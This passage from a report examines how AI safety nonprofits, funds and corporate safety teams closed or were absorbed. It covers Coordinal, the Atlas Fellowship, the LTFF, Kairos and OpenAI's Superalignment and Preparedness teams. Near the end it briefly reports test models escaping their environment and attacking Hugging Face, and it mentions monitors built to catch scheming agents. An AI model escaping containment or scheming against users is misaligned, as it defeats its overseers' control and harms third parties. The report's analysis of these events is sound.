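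Mehta's figures also weaken the claim as applied to Coordinal. The RE-Bench push cost $30,000, less than a quarter of what the company had raised. In hindsight, Mehta would have run it six to ten months earlier and ignored the platform. So $125,000 was enough for a convincing experiment, though too little for the platform. A funder could reduce the risk of harm by paying for one such experiment and agreeing with the founder in advance on what result would justify continuing.

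### Whether a founder needs a cofounder

Mehta came to see the common advice that founders should not start alone as partly a way for funders and investors to protect themselves, since a second founder makes it less likely that they will lose their investment when one person leaves. The founder suffers the consequences of a bad match. Mehta thought both splits were right and regretted only that they had not happened sooner, or that the partnerships had begun at all.

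Elverlin knew the advice against one-person startups and had three colleagues at AISafety.com, but still did a disproportionate share of the work and later thought this should have been a warning. Both AISafety.com and Coordinal Research had enough founders to satisfy an investor who looked only at the number.

But Mehta's account also contains the best argument for having a partner. Mehta was running the organization, doing the research engineering and building the cloud system, often alone, and by spring 2026 no longer wanted to work that way. A partner might have pointed out months earlier that the interface was confusing, and one with a strong publication record might also have answered Coefficient Giving's objection.

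Mehta needed help but could have gotten it without giving somebody half the company. The two could have worked together on one paid project for a month or two before dividing the shares. They could also have stayed separate. Bloom and Neuronpedia, for example, received separate grants in the same month, and their collaboration grew from there. Mehta reached a similar conclusion, writing that independent funding, a loose affiliation and no organization might have been better.

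None of Mehta's readers challenged these three lessons, and most thanked Mehta for being frank. Mehta had refused to give funders numerical estimates of how much Coordinal would reduce the risk of catastrophe because the numbers seemed meaningless, but now regretted the refusal and attributed it to ego. One commenter disagreed and thought Mehta had been right to refuse, because made-up numbers are arbitrary and too imprecise to guide decisions. Mehta replied that one potential funder had declined specifically because there was no estimate, and that funders need some way to compare projects. Mehta still doubted the numbers but would now supply them to get the money.

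### Tests that would have cost little

Both startups left their riskiest assumptions until late. Most of them could have been tested for about $1,000 or less.

| Startup | Assumption | An early test | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISafety.com | A company will pay for automated email handling | Do the work by hand for a month or two | Staff time |
| AISafety.com | GPT-3's failures reveal a lasting limit of language models | Give the same written cases to GPT-3 models of different sizes, and to each new model | Tens of dollars |
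| Coordinal | The scaffold can do research engineering | Run RE-Bench once | $1,000 |
| Coordinal | Safety researchers want the service | Take ten requests by email and return the reports | $1,000 |
| Coordinal | The scaffold will stay ahead of commercial agents | Repeat five tasks with each new agent | $500 per release |

A commenter suggested the first test to Elverlin, a "Wizard of Oz" trial in which people secretly or openly do the work that software will do later. Elverlin thought this might have been feasible. Speed was a large part of AISafety.com's offer, but the client would probably have accepted slower service for the first couple of months, and the company could then have "failed faster". The client's automation department might have revealed its intentions a year earlier, before the team had spent months on Microsoft's cloud.

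That trial would not have tested Elverlin's theory about strategic reasoning, but a few dozen written cases would have been a start. OpenAI already sold GPT-3 in several sizes. If the larger versions had made sensible departures from procedure more often than the smaller ones, Elverlin would have had reason to expect the failures to disappear as models improved. If every version had failed, the result would have been unclear, because the trial could not distinguish a permanent limit from one that later models would overcome. The only check then would have been to repeat the cases with each new model, which would have cost almost nothing.

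The RE-Bench figure in the table comes from Mehta's final push. Seventeen full runs of seven tasks and 77 single attempts make 196 attempts. Spread evenly across them, $30,000 is about $150 per attempt, or slightly more than $1,000 per full run. The email trial's cost uses Coordinal Research's estimate of $100 per project. Ten researchers with real requests would have shown the founders what people wanted to automate and how they described it without an interface to constrain them.

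Mehta could have started on RE-Bench in the summer of 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 was already available and Coordinal had money. The same rise to 1.624 would then have come before Intology's announcement, Google's 1.04, and Mehta's request to Coefficient Giving for $1 million.

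## Closures by choice: the Atlas Fellowship, Alvea and the Long-Term Future Fund

Mehta kept Coordinal Research going until the founder's energy and most of the money were gone. The leaders of four other organizations stopped while they still had money because they thought the money or their own time would do more good elsewhere.

All four organizations are borderline cases for this report. The Atlas Fellowship was a talent program for high school students, with AI as only one of its topics. Alvea was a biosecurity company that developed vaccines. The LTFF funded AI safety, but it was founded in 2017 and the forecasting group QURI in 2019, both before the report's 2021 cutoff. But the four shared funders and staff with the younger AI safety organizations, and they show how leaders decide to stop when nobody forces them to.

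### The Atlas Fellowship

Atlas invited students aged 13 to 19 to free 11-day programs, mostly in Berkeley, where they practiced careful reasoning and discussed problems such as global poverty and risks from AI. It held five programs in 2022. Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, a summary of Atlas's tax returns, puts attendance at 106, while Atlas counted 111 fellows on its website.

Open Philanthropy awarded Atlas $5 million in March 2022, $1.8 million that December and $2 million in 2023, as part of its effort to bring more people into work on global catastrophic risks. The FTX Future Fund awarded another $5 million, according to *Atlas Fellowship*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. These grants total $13.8 million, though Atlas may not have received or kept all of the Future Fund's money after FTX collapsed.

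Much of this funding was for scholarships. In February 2023, a forum user asked in *Why do 100 high-schoolers need $50k each* what the large awards were for, since older summer programs such as SPARC and ESPR already attracted talented students. By April, Atlas was advertising $10,000 scholarships.

In Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), a co-founder announced that there would be no more programs and gave three reasons. Funders were now unlikely to pay for the co-founder's hoped-for expansion to hundreds of students a year. The program had helped its fellows, but less than the co-founder had hoped. AI was advancing so fast that the co-founder and other staff expected to have more impact working on AI safety, and they planned to look for jobs in that field.

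Funding limited Atlas's growth more than its survival, since Open Philanthropy had made a new grant that same year. Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, which also draws on tax filings, lists expenses of $4.46 million for 2023. Atlas had room for at most 100 fellows that year, so it spent at least $44,600 per fellow. At that rate, expanding to 300 fellows would have cost more than $13 million a year, although a larger program would have spread its fixed costs over more fellows.

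The evidence on impact was mixed. In the spring of 2023, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* reported a survey in which the median fellow, several months after the program, used reasoning techniques about once a week, up from once a month. The organizer who wrote the post thought the program had been "fairly transformative" for about 30 percent of fellows. These results may still have disappointed founders who hoped for more. Because the fellows were teenagers, any effect on their careers would take years to appear, so Atlas's leaders were judging the program mainly by early signs. The co-founder wrote that they had evaluated its impact thoroughly but did not publish the results.

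#### Scholarships still owed

Atlas had unspent money, which its closing letter did not mention. Grantable lists total assets of $3.97 million at the end of 2023 and $2.18 million a year later. Atlas could not spend all of it freely because it still owed scholarships from earlier years. In 2024 it paid $688,100 to fellows who requested money for approved study or career expenses, according to Impala. It also gave $10,000 to a Swiss nonprofit that works on global risks.

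The scholarship payments and that year's deficit of about $187,000 account for roughly half of the fall in assets. The other $900,000 or so may have gone to bills from the last programs or back to a funder. At the end of 2024, the Atlas program had ended, but the nonprofit still existed as a dormant legal entity, with three officers who each gave it half an hour a week.

### Alvea

Alvea started in late 2021 to develop a vaccine against the Omicron variant of COVID-19 as fast as possible. Its DNA vaccine could be kept at room temperature, so poorer countries could have distributed it without freezers. Alvea began a clinical trial in less than six months, a record for a startup. It dropped the vaccine during the trial's follow-up period because early effectiveness results were disappointing and regulators had made it easier for makers of mRNA vaccines to update their products.

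Alvea was designed for a single sprint, but after that went well, its leaders kept the company going and looked for other uses for a team that could develop drugs quickly. They spent the second half of 2022 on an inhaled vaccine meant to work against many variants, but decided its underlying technologies were not ready for a trial.

Then both of Alvea's sources of money shrank at once. Philanthropic funding for expensive projects fell sharply in late 2022, and venture capital for young biotechnology companies dropped to a historic low. Alvea had hired about 35 people within its first few months and had been slow to cut its spending after the first sprint. It laid off staff in two rounds. It also offered fast drug development as a service to other drug companies and pitched to more than 50 of them. It finished two pilot projects and lined up a first customer for a full development program.

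Alvea closed soon after this modest success. As its executives studied the new business more closely, they concluded that it would take too long to have much impact and would probably not earn enough to justify several more years of work. One co-founder was optimistic about sales but worried that the business would tie up staff who could do something better, while others doubted that the company could ever reach its potential. The executives were unanimous about closing, although no single result was decisive.

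Alvea's executives returned the remaining money to investors, who could then use it for something else, rather than spend it all on a plan the executives no longer believed in. Alvea did not publish the amount, so outsiders cannot tell how much the early closure saved. Cutting costs a year earlier would have left more to return, as the optimistic co-founder more or less admitted.

Some of Alvea's work continued. The company tried to transfer its more promising vaccine technologies to partner companies, and it helped start Panoplia Laboratories, a nonprofit for early research on vaccines and treatments. Alvea's former head of research leads Panoplia, and many of Alvea's scientists joined. A nonprofit suited this research better because it did not have to become profitable.

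### Why the LTFF's managers stepped back

Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, announced its closure on 11 August 2026. The successor fund launched the same day, according to *Transformative AI Fund*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum. The LTFF had more money left than in its worst months of 2023, when AI Safety Support was waiting for a decision. Over its life it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000.

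In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh wrote that AI safety had few other funders in 2017. Others had since set up large programs for technical research, policy, field-building and career changes. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable than continuing the fund. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors can share the cost of grants.

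Parikh also thought the field was shorter on the ability to notice an important, overlooked idea and act on it quickly than on hours for evaluating applications. People who make grants full-time spend little time building organizations or doing research, so they rarely form deep opinions of their own. The LTFF had therefore relied mostly on part-time managers whose main work resembled that of their grantees. But dedicated staff are better suited to handling hundreds of small grants inside a large charity, and the managers did not want that role.

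The host charity was another source of friction. EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had planned to merge by July 2025, when the organization that housed both was winding down. The merger put the LTFF inside CEA. Legally awkward grants were often the ones that excited Parikh most. Some also put CEA's reputation at risk, and Parikh gradually began to avoid considering grants that would be hard for CEA to handle. Parikh thought CEA's caution was reasonable and called the disagreement a matter of preference. The new fund can still make such grants, and CEA is working on easier procedures for them.

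#### Whether others really do this work

The successor's launch post, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, partly contradicts the idea that others now do what the LTFF did. It argues that the market for small, speculative grants "needs many more funders" and that many institutions do not make grants as small as $25,000. The new fund had a reason to emphasize the gap because it was raising money, while Parikh, who was leaving, had a reason to emphasize how many others could help. Still, Parikh did not think the gap had closed completely, and part of the LTFF's money went to the new fund so that people without connections could still apply at any time.

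The LTFF's history is also a reason for caution. In January 2022, people seriously discussed closing it and giving its main tasks to another organization. Nearly three years later, one of its managers observed that many of the proposed replacements had never appeared, and that others had shut down early or done less than planned. The manager wanted the LTFF to continue until solid replacements existed. By August 2026, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund existed, but both were brand new.

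The Transformative AI Fund also takes the opposite view of staffing. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and is hiring a second grantmaker. It credits the success of another CEA fund, for animal welfare, mainly to that fund's leader going full-time. Slow replies to applicants were one of the LTFF's chronic weaknesses, and a full-time team will probably answer faster. It will be much harder to measure whether the team chooses better projects. The fund has promised quarterly reports that include its response times, but it expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal, so a few quarters will reveal little about its judgment.

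### How the fund divided its last $3.7 million

The managers believed they owed donors the greatest possible impact within the fund's purpose. They kept about $2.8 million, three-quarters of the balance, for existing applicants and other projects of the kind the LTFF had always supported. They used the remaining $0.9 million or so as a seed grant for the Transformative AI Fund, allowing it to start making grants before raising its own money.

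Most of the larger share was to go through Lightcone Commons. In the launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka expected the LTFF to contribute about $2 million to a first round of $15 million to $25 million. If both figures hold, about $0.8 million would remain for grants through the LTFF's normal process.

On the platform, evaluators list projects in the order they would fund them, and funders decide which evaluators to follow and how closely. Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. If the LTFF, with $2 million, and a donor with $8 million both want to give a project its first $100,000, the LTFF pays $20,000 and the donor pays $80,000. If only the LTFF wants the project to have another $50,000, it pays the full amount. The LTFF's remaining money therefore goes further on projects that richer funders also like, and it can still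 support projects that no other funder wants.

This method avoided a common problem for closing funds, which may have to lower their standards to spend everything in time. It also let the managers whom donors had trusted choose most of the grants. Lundin's team, however, will decide how to use the seed grant, which is a quarter of the money. Parikh agreed to advise the new fund, but donors who gave because they trusted the old managers have less assurance about how this share will be used.

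#### Pending applications

The LTFF copied almost all of its live applications to Lightcone Commons, provided that applicants had agreed to let other funders see them, so those applicants did not need to apply again. The LTFF also continued to consider live applications itself and promised every applicant an answer. If applicants had given permission, it could pass promising applications to the Transformative AI Fund, including ones it had rejected, and would tell the applicants if it did.

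This arrangement is much better for applicants than the silence AI Safety Support faced in 2023, because several funders could see an application at once. But it could still be slow. Lightcone Commons accepted applications for its first round until 22 August and planned to announce recommendations by 22 October, so even someone who applied on the last day could wait two months.

#### The conflict-of-interest objection

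Habryka was a manager of the LTFF, ran the platform that would receive most of its balance and planned to help choose the grants. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its usual fees (3 percent for the platform and 2 percent for evaluators) on the LTFF's contribution.

One reader welcomed this but thought it missed the bigger problem, which was that conflicts of interest can bias decisions about who gets the money. In such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader considered this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognized it.

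Any bias toward friends could matter more than the waived fees. On a contribution of $2 million, the fees come to about $100,000, while bias could affect the whole $2 million. The platform provides some protection by encouraging evaluators to let all funders read and challenge their assessments. But evaluators may restrict who sees them, and the LTFF's former donors would not normally see them at all. The managers could also have promised to publish, with each final grant, any close personal or professional tie between the recipient and the person who recommended the grant.

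The LTFF could also have given its whole balance to the Transformative AI Fund and none to Lightcone, but its donors had given money for the LTFF managers to allocate using their own judgment. People who know a small field well enough to choose good projects usually also know the people in it, so the managers could reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it.

### Why the name did not pass to the new fund

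CEA could have kept the LTFF's name and replaced its managers. Parikh opposed this because the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. A new team under the old name would have had a reputation it had not earned and taken the blame for the LTFF's mistakes. The scope had also changed slightly, from the long-term future in general to the effects of powerful AI.

When the LTFF's name was retired, its recommendation from Giving What We Can did not pass to the new fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the charity had based the recommendation on its own evaluation of the LTFF, which could not carry over to a fund with a different team. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to be evaluated in early 2027, when it should have grants to examine. Until then, it has to raise money without the recommendation.

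This outcome follows from Parikh's reasoning, and other donors should probably be as careful as Giving What We Can. But the timing was bad for small donors. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, the only other fund Giving What We Can relied on in this area, was also closing. It had raised money from more than 2,000 donors since 2022 and granted over $3.5 million. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements to evaluate, but only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready. Small donors had fewer evaluated options than a year earlier, even though AI safety was attracting more money than ever.

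### QURI's maintenance mode

In June 2026, QURI's founder, Ozzie Gooen, announced a move to an AI safety job at Google DeepMind, which seemed to have higher expected value than continuing QURI. For the previous year, Gooen had been almost the only person working on QURI's forecasting and estimation tools. Gooen had also become more worried that powerful AI might arrive soon and felt short of money for computing.

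Gooen would keep Guesstimate, SquiggleHub and a newer tool, RoastMyPost, running, with hosting, security updates and occasional improvements from outside contributors. QURI would formally end Foretold and Metaforecast, which had not worked for some time. It had enough committed funding to cover servers, upkeep, legal work and bookkeeping for at least four years. Gooen remained president of the board and kept a couple of part-time contractors.

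Maintenance mode made sense because the important tools were cheap to run and researchers still used them. Arkose could not have kept its calls going this way, because someone had to make each one.

A reader offered to take QURI over and expand it, at a cost of about $1 million over two years. Gooen was open to a conversation but doubted there was much to take over. QURI had a simple brand, a small community and little intellectual property, so someone with new research plans might do just as well by starting a new organization. Gooen warned that raising the money would be difficult. QURI had usually asked for much less than $1 million, and raising even that was "definitely not trivial". The FTX Future Fund and later a forecasting fund at Coefficient Giving had both been interested in this kind of work, but they closed fairly quickly.

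QURI therefore closed by choice, but funding influenced the decision. With a larger computing budget and two or three colleagues, Gooen might have found the DeepMind offer less attractive. Better language models had also weakened the case for the tools, because people could ask a model for help with estimates that had once required special software.

### What made it possible to stop

These leaders had time to choose because they still had money. Atlas could keep its promises to students for at least a year after its last program, and QURI could fund four years of upkeep. An organization that waits until its last month has to spend its remaining money on whatever is most urgent, as the Center for AI Policy did, and has nothing to return or pass on.

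Money alone is usually enough to keep an organization going, but in all four cases the leaders also had something else they wanted to do. Atlas's staff planned to work on AI safety, many of Alvea's scientists moved to Panoplia Laboratories, Gooen had a job offer, and some of the LTFF's managers continued to make grants through other funds. Good alternatives make it easier to leave and raise the standard the current project has to meet. As AI safety jobs become more numerous and better funded, more founders may reasonably decide that their own organization is no longer the best place for them. Small organizations that depend on one person will be the most exposed to this.

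An attractive alternative can also distort a leader's judgment. A job at a large AI company offers security and colleagues that a founder working nearly alone lacks, regardless of how much good the work does. Gooen deliberated for a long time, and nothing suggests that the stated reason was insincere. But donors cannot check a private estimate that one job will do more good than another.

These decisions rested on weaker evidence than a funder would normally accept from an applicant. Atlas relied largely on surveys and its staff's impressions. The LTFF's managers offered no measurement of their fund's impact. Alvea dropped its first vaccine because of trial data, but the company continued for about another year and then closed on the basis of forecasts.

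Leaders who decide to stop can act on weaker evidence because they need to convince only themselves and their board. Founders normally have strong incentives to think well of their project, so their conclusions also deserve some trust when they admit that it fell short while they could still afford to continue. Atlas's co-founder admitted this most plainly, perhaps because Atlas had set a measurable goal of hundreds of students a year. Alvea's first sprint also had a measurable goal, as well as a natural end, but its leaders had no comparable test for the company that followed.

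## Projects moved or dissolved by the organizations that housed them

Atlas, Alvea and QURI stopped when their own leaders decided to, but people who run a program inside a larger organization, or on money that someone else administers, may not have that choice. Their host can close, reorganize or lose interest in the work, and its managers then decide whether the program moves elsewhere or ends. Lack of money is often not the reason. The AI Safety Fund still had grants to make when its administrator went out of business, and OpenAI was preparing for a very large stock market listing when it last reorganized its safety staff.

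### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million for research on frontier models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The four companies are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They left the grantmaking to the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy that had worked since 1997 on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health.

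Meridian closed for financial reasons unrelated to AI safety. On 12 May 2025, Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was in a financial crisis because it had fewer projects coming in and funding for American nonprofits had become scarce. Its board chair said that recent shifts in government policy had worsened an already difficult financial position. Meridian planned to lay off most of its staff, put its general counsel in charge and finish the wind-down by the end of September. The Forum dates the announcement to June rather than May.

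Meridian committed to finding a new sponsor for every organization it fiscally sponsored. For its other initiatives, it promised only to look into transfers and pursue those that were feasible and good for its partners. The Forum, whose members had paid for much of the AI Safety Fund, began to manage the fund directly.

The fund continued to make grants. In late 2024, while Meridian was still in charge, it had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, dated 11 December 2025, lists 11 winners from more than 100 proposals. They shared over $5 million, or more than $450,000 each on average. Four were universities, and others were established safety groups such as Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio. None of the 11 project titles mentions synthetic content,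 perhaps because the proposals on that subject were weaker.

The public list of winners came out about a year after the call for proposals. Meridian's closure may have caused some of this delay, but carefully reviewing 100 proposals also takes months, and the winners may have heard earlier.

The fund's scope has narrowed. In April 2024 it planned open rounds on identifying the risks of frontier models, testing ways to reduce those risks, and putting the remedies into practice. It also invited researchers from any discipline to comment on its agenda. The Forum now intends to spend what is left on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", but it has not said how much that is. If the fund started with only slightly more than $10 million, the December grants used about half of it and the first round came out of the other half. One or two million dollars may remain, and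 with that amount the fund would have to specialize under any manager.

#### An industry body as grantmaker

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (2024) described the fund as "administered independently" by Meridian. This independence was always partial, because AI companies supplied much of the money and the fund paid only for research on deployed versions of frontier models, often those same companies' products. But Meridian served as an intermediary between the companies and the grants, and an advisory committee was to guide how the fund shared its results.

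The companies' own association now manages a fund that pays for outside evaluations of their models. A researcher who hopes for a second grant has some reason to avoid embarrassing those companies. The change also affects the fund's philanthropic donors, who contributed when it had a neutral administrator.

The December list shows no obvious favoritism. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and SecureBio will test whether agents can carry out tasks that lead to large-scale harm. Either project could produce results that a member company dislikes. The four companies compete with each other, so one could not easily block a study just because it expected to look bad.

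But the list is weak evidence about how the Forum will choose in future, because the topics date from Meridian's time. The companies also share some interests. For example, all four might prefer a study of how criminals misuse AI to one that strengthens the case for strict regulation. Such a bias would affect which proposals the Forum rejected and what it counted as an urgent bottleneck, and outsiders cannot see either decision. A future round that the Forum designs from the start will be a better test.

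The Forum could make that test easier by naming its reviewers and stating whether employees of member companies can vote. The December announcement mentions only "a rigorous review process". Under Meridian, the fund promised to publish the results of the research it paid for. The change of manager will matter less if the Forum keeps this promise even when the results are unflattering.

### University groups pass to Kairos

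Open Philanthropy no longer wanted to handle small grants, so in July 2025 it transferred most of the student AI safety groups it funded to Kairos, a field-building nonprofit that was then about a year old. CEA had run a program for university groups before 2022. Open Philanthropy replaced that program with its own in mid-2022 and funded both effective altruism groups and AI safety groups. In 2024 it decided to return the effective altruism groups to CEA and keep the AI safety groups.

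In its 2024 post, Open Philanthropy said that it was making grants in more and more areas and that supporting student groups well took a lot of energy. CEA already mentored the organizers and knew them better. Open Philanthropy considered itself an "okay home" for the program but didn't think it was set up to be an excellent one. It gave similar reasons in 2025, writing that it had previously had no clear candidate to take over the AI safety groups, but that Kairos now had a strong team and a record of supporting organizers.

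Both times, Open Philanthropy stressed that it still thought highly of student groups. Funders have an obvious motive to say this when they withdraw, but a later grant supports it. In 2026 Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, awarded Kairos $50 million over two years, and Kairos planned to use part of it to expand its work with groups.

#### What changed for the organizers

The two transfers gave organizers different amounts of notice. Effective altruism groups could apply to the old program until 31 December 2024, and the Centre for Effective Altruism published a guide to what would happen next. Open Philanthropy closed its program for AI safety groups on the day it announced the change, but Kairos had a replacement ready, called Pathfinder, with applications due by 6 August.

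Kairos said its admission standard and funding amounts would be similar to Open Philanthropy's. New groups would initially get $500, then longer-term funding based on a budget they drew up with a mentor. Experienced organizers who did not want a mentor could apply just for funding at any time of year.

Open Philanthropy had paid grants into organizers' bank accounts, but groups without a legal entity would now use a card with a spending limit, provided through BERI, a charity that acted as their fiscal sponsor. Kairos expected this to be quicker and to simplify the organizers' taxes. It had not yet decided how to pay graduate students who received a stipend.

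Undergraduate organizers had suffered a larger loss before the transfer, when Open Philanthropy ended their stipends as part of the changes it announced in 2024. The stipends had typically been $21 to $27 an hour in the United States. Open Philanthropy called the decision difficult, but said that paying undergraduates to run a club part-time was unusual and that it did not want organizers to have to defend their pay while explaining unconventional ideas.

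Readers objected to the cut. One thought that students with financial need should still be able to get a stipend, since unpaid work favors people with family money. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone argued that giving up cost-effective grants to look frugal wastes money, and that organizers would find the new policy harder to explain than the old one. Another reader replied that reputation is part of what a student group's funding pays for, so it should count in any calculation of cost-effectiveness. Open Philanthropy kept the cut for undergraduates but edited its post in January 2025 to clarify that it would still fund graduate students. Because Open Philanthropy had already made the unpopular cut, Kairos could truthfully promise similar funding when it took over.

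Dividing the program by subject also left it unclear who would support groups that belonged to neither effective altruism nor AI safety, such as forecasting and biosecurity clubs. A reader asked in 2024 what would happen to them. CEA's staff had no conclusive answer and had referred the reader to Open Philanthropy. There were few such groups, since nearly all the money outside effective altruism went to AI safety, but small clubs are less likely to find another funder.

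### Kairos as a home for other people's programs

Kairos had started by adopting two existing programs, describing itself in its late 2024 launch announcement as their "new institutional home". One, a mentoring scheme for university organizers, had recently left CEA and later became part of Pathfinder. The other was SPAR, a part-time online program, already in its fifth round, in which newcomers spend three months on a research project with an experienced mentor. Kairos did not explain in the announcement why SPAR needed a new home.

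Kairos gave a reason for next adopting the Global Challenges Project, which runs three-day workshops on AI safety and biosecurity. It wrote that the project's leaders had "accepted other opportunities" and that it was adopting the project so the workshops could continue. They would pause briefly, probably until March or April 2026, while Kairos looked for a new director. Kairos thought well of the workshops, though its evidence was imprecise. It estimated that their effect on each participant was "within an order of magnitude" of SPAR's, at about the same cost. That estimate would still hold if SPAR were nine times as effective.

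The Atlas Fellowship had also lost its leaders to other work, and it shut down. The Global Challenges Project had an option that Atlas lacked, because Kairos did not exist in 2023. A founder who wants to leave can now hand the program to a host instead of staying or closing it, provided that the program can run without its founder and the host likes it enough to recruit a successor.

Kairos's programs have grown since the transfers. In its 2026 funding announcement, Kairos reported that Pathfinder had gone from 15 organizers a semester to over 100. Some of that growth came from Open Philanthropy's former grantees joining the program. SPAR had grown fivefold, and Kairos expected it to accept more than 500 people from 6,000 applications. Kairos also planned six in-person workshops between June and November, with about 30 people at each.

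Kairos counted around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs in AI safety after going through its programs. An AI agent searched for them online, and staff then checked each one. The count shows that the programs reach people who go on to work in the field, but some of the 80 would have found such jobs anyway. Kairos acknowledged this but believed, partly from surveys before and after its programs, that it was mainly responsible for a large share of the 80 entering the field.

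#### One funder and one host

SPAR, the workshops and the funding for most university AI safety groups were managed separately in mid-2024. The transfers have made them all depend on Kairos, a small organization, so serious trouble there would put all of them at risk. Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and twelve when it announced the $50 million, and it aimed to have 18 by the end of the year.

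Some readers of Kairos's announcement worried about this growth. One warned Kairos against scaling too quickly and told it to be prepared to fire people afterwards. This reader also feared it was spreading itself "quite thin" across many new projects whose success would be harder to measure than Kairos expected. But another reader, who runs a university group and knows the programs well, thought the team was careful about whom it selected and trained.

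The student groups have not gained a second source of money, because Coefficient Giving still funds them through Kairos. Kairos thanked the grantmakers there for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its expansion. The arrangement saves the funder a lot of work, because it can make one decision about Kairos instead of hundreds about clubs. It also gives organizers more attention than a large foundation could. But if the funder loses confidence in Kairos, all of Kairos's grantees could lose their funding at the same time.

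### Absorption: three safety teams at OpenAI

When a parent organization absorbs a project, no outside organization takes responsibility for it. The employees usually keep their jobs, and some continue to do much the same work, but the team loses its separate leadership, priorities and name. A company may have good reasons for this, since safety specialists who sit with the people building a model can influence it earlier than a separate team can. But the specialists also have a new manager, who may want them to do different work.

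OpenAI has dissolved two teams of this kind and, according to the Financial Times, a third. The teams had far more funding than Arkose or AI Safety Support, but they show how much harder it is to track a project that ends inside a company.

#### Superalignment

OpenAI formed the Superalignment team in July 2023 under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team's task was to work out how to safely build AI smarter than humans. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

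OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. Leike wrote on X that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. The two accounts are compatible because OpenAI was describing where the remaining staff would go, while Leike was describing the conditions the team had worked under.

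Several people who might have continued the work at OpenAI soon left too. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025) reports that John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, went to Anthropic in August 2024. Lilian Weng, who led safety, left in November. Both later joined Thinking Machines, the startup of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati. Leike had already moved to Anthropic, and Sutskever had founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Much of the team's expertise therefore left OpenAI but stayed in the field.

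OpenAI had promised the computing power to the team. Once the team's members worked in other groups, outsiders had no clear way to tell how much of it OpenAI was using on the original problem. A company that makes such a promise could also commit to reporting this use if the team is broken up.

#### Mission Alignment

In September 2024 OpenAI created another team, Mission Alignment, to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On the same day that Murati announced her departure, Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that Joshua Achiam would lead the team.

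The public learned of the team's end in February 2026 from the newsletter Platformer. Its article *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams in the preceding weeks and that Achiam would become OpenAI's "chief futurist". Platformer's author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor, but the report gives specific details.

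What was lost is difficult to judge because Mission Alignment's purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission among colleagues, and its success would have shown mainly in discussions inside the company. When a research team closes, outsiders can at least see whether similar papers continue to appear. Mission Alignment's seven members might promote the mission better from different parts of OpenAI than they did as one group, or they might be too busy with their new jobs.

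#### Preparedness

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, and designed ways to prevent this. Its head stepped down in spring 2025. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), citing Wired, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one vice president, Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, whose work included the preparedness evaluations, left the company. Saachi Jain took over as interim head.

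The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin's (2026) summary of that report for The Next Web, senior staff in existing teams now handle biological risk, cybersecurity and other subjects separately. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly regarded the change as streamlining before its stock market listing.

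OpenAI disputed this the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web added the statement to its article and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

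The two sides largely agree about who does the work but disagree about whether three specialists with the same boss are still a team. Constantin objected that no single team now "holds the whole picture". Jain can see the whole picture if the three leaders keep her informed and she has time to compare their findings, but as head of safety she has many other duties. Some dangers also span more than one of the three subjects. For example, an AI agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company's computers is both a cybersecurity problem and a failure of control.

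OpenAI had just had such an incident, in which models it was testing escaped their controlled environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* puts the change to Preparedness "just days" after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The timing looks bad but is weak evidence of the motive, because OpenAI had already been rearranging its safety staff earlier in July and the change may have been the next step in that plan. It was still a risky time to make responsibilities less clear.

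### Who decides, and what outsiders can see

When a project was handed over, its old or new host publicly announced what would happen next. The public learned about OpenAI's changes mostly from journalists.

| Project | Who decided | How the public learned | How an outsider can check what continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Meridian closed, and the Forum took over | Notices from both | Lists of grantees |
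| University AI safety groups | Open Philanthropy | Posts by the funder and Kairos | Kairos's applications and figures |
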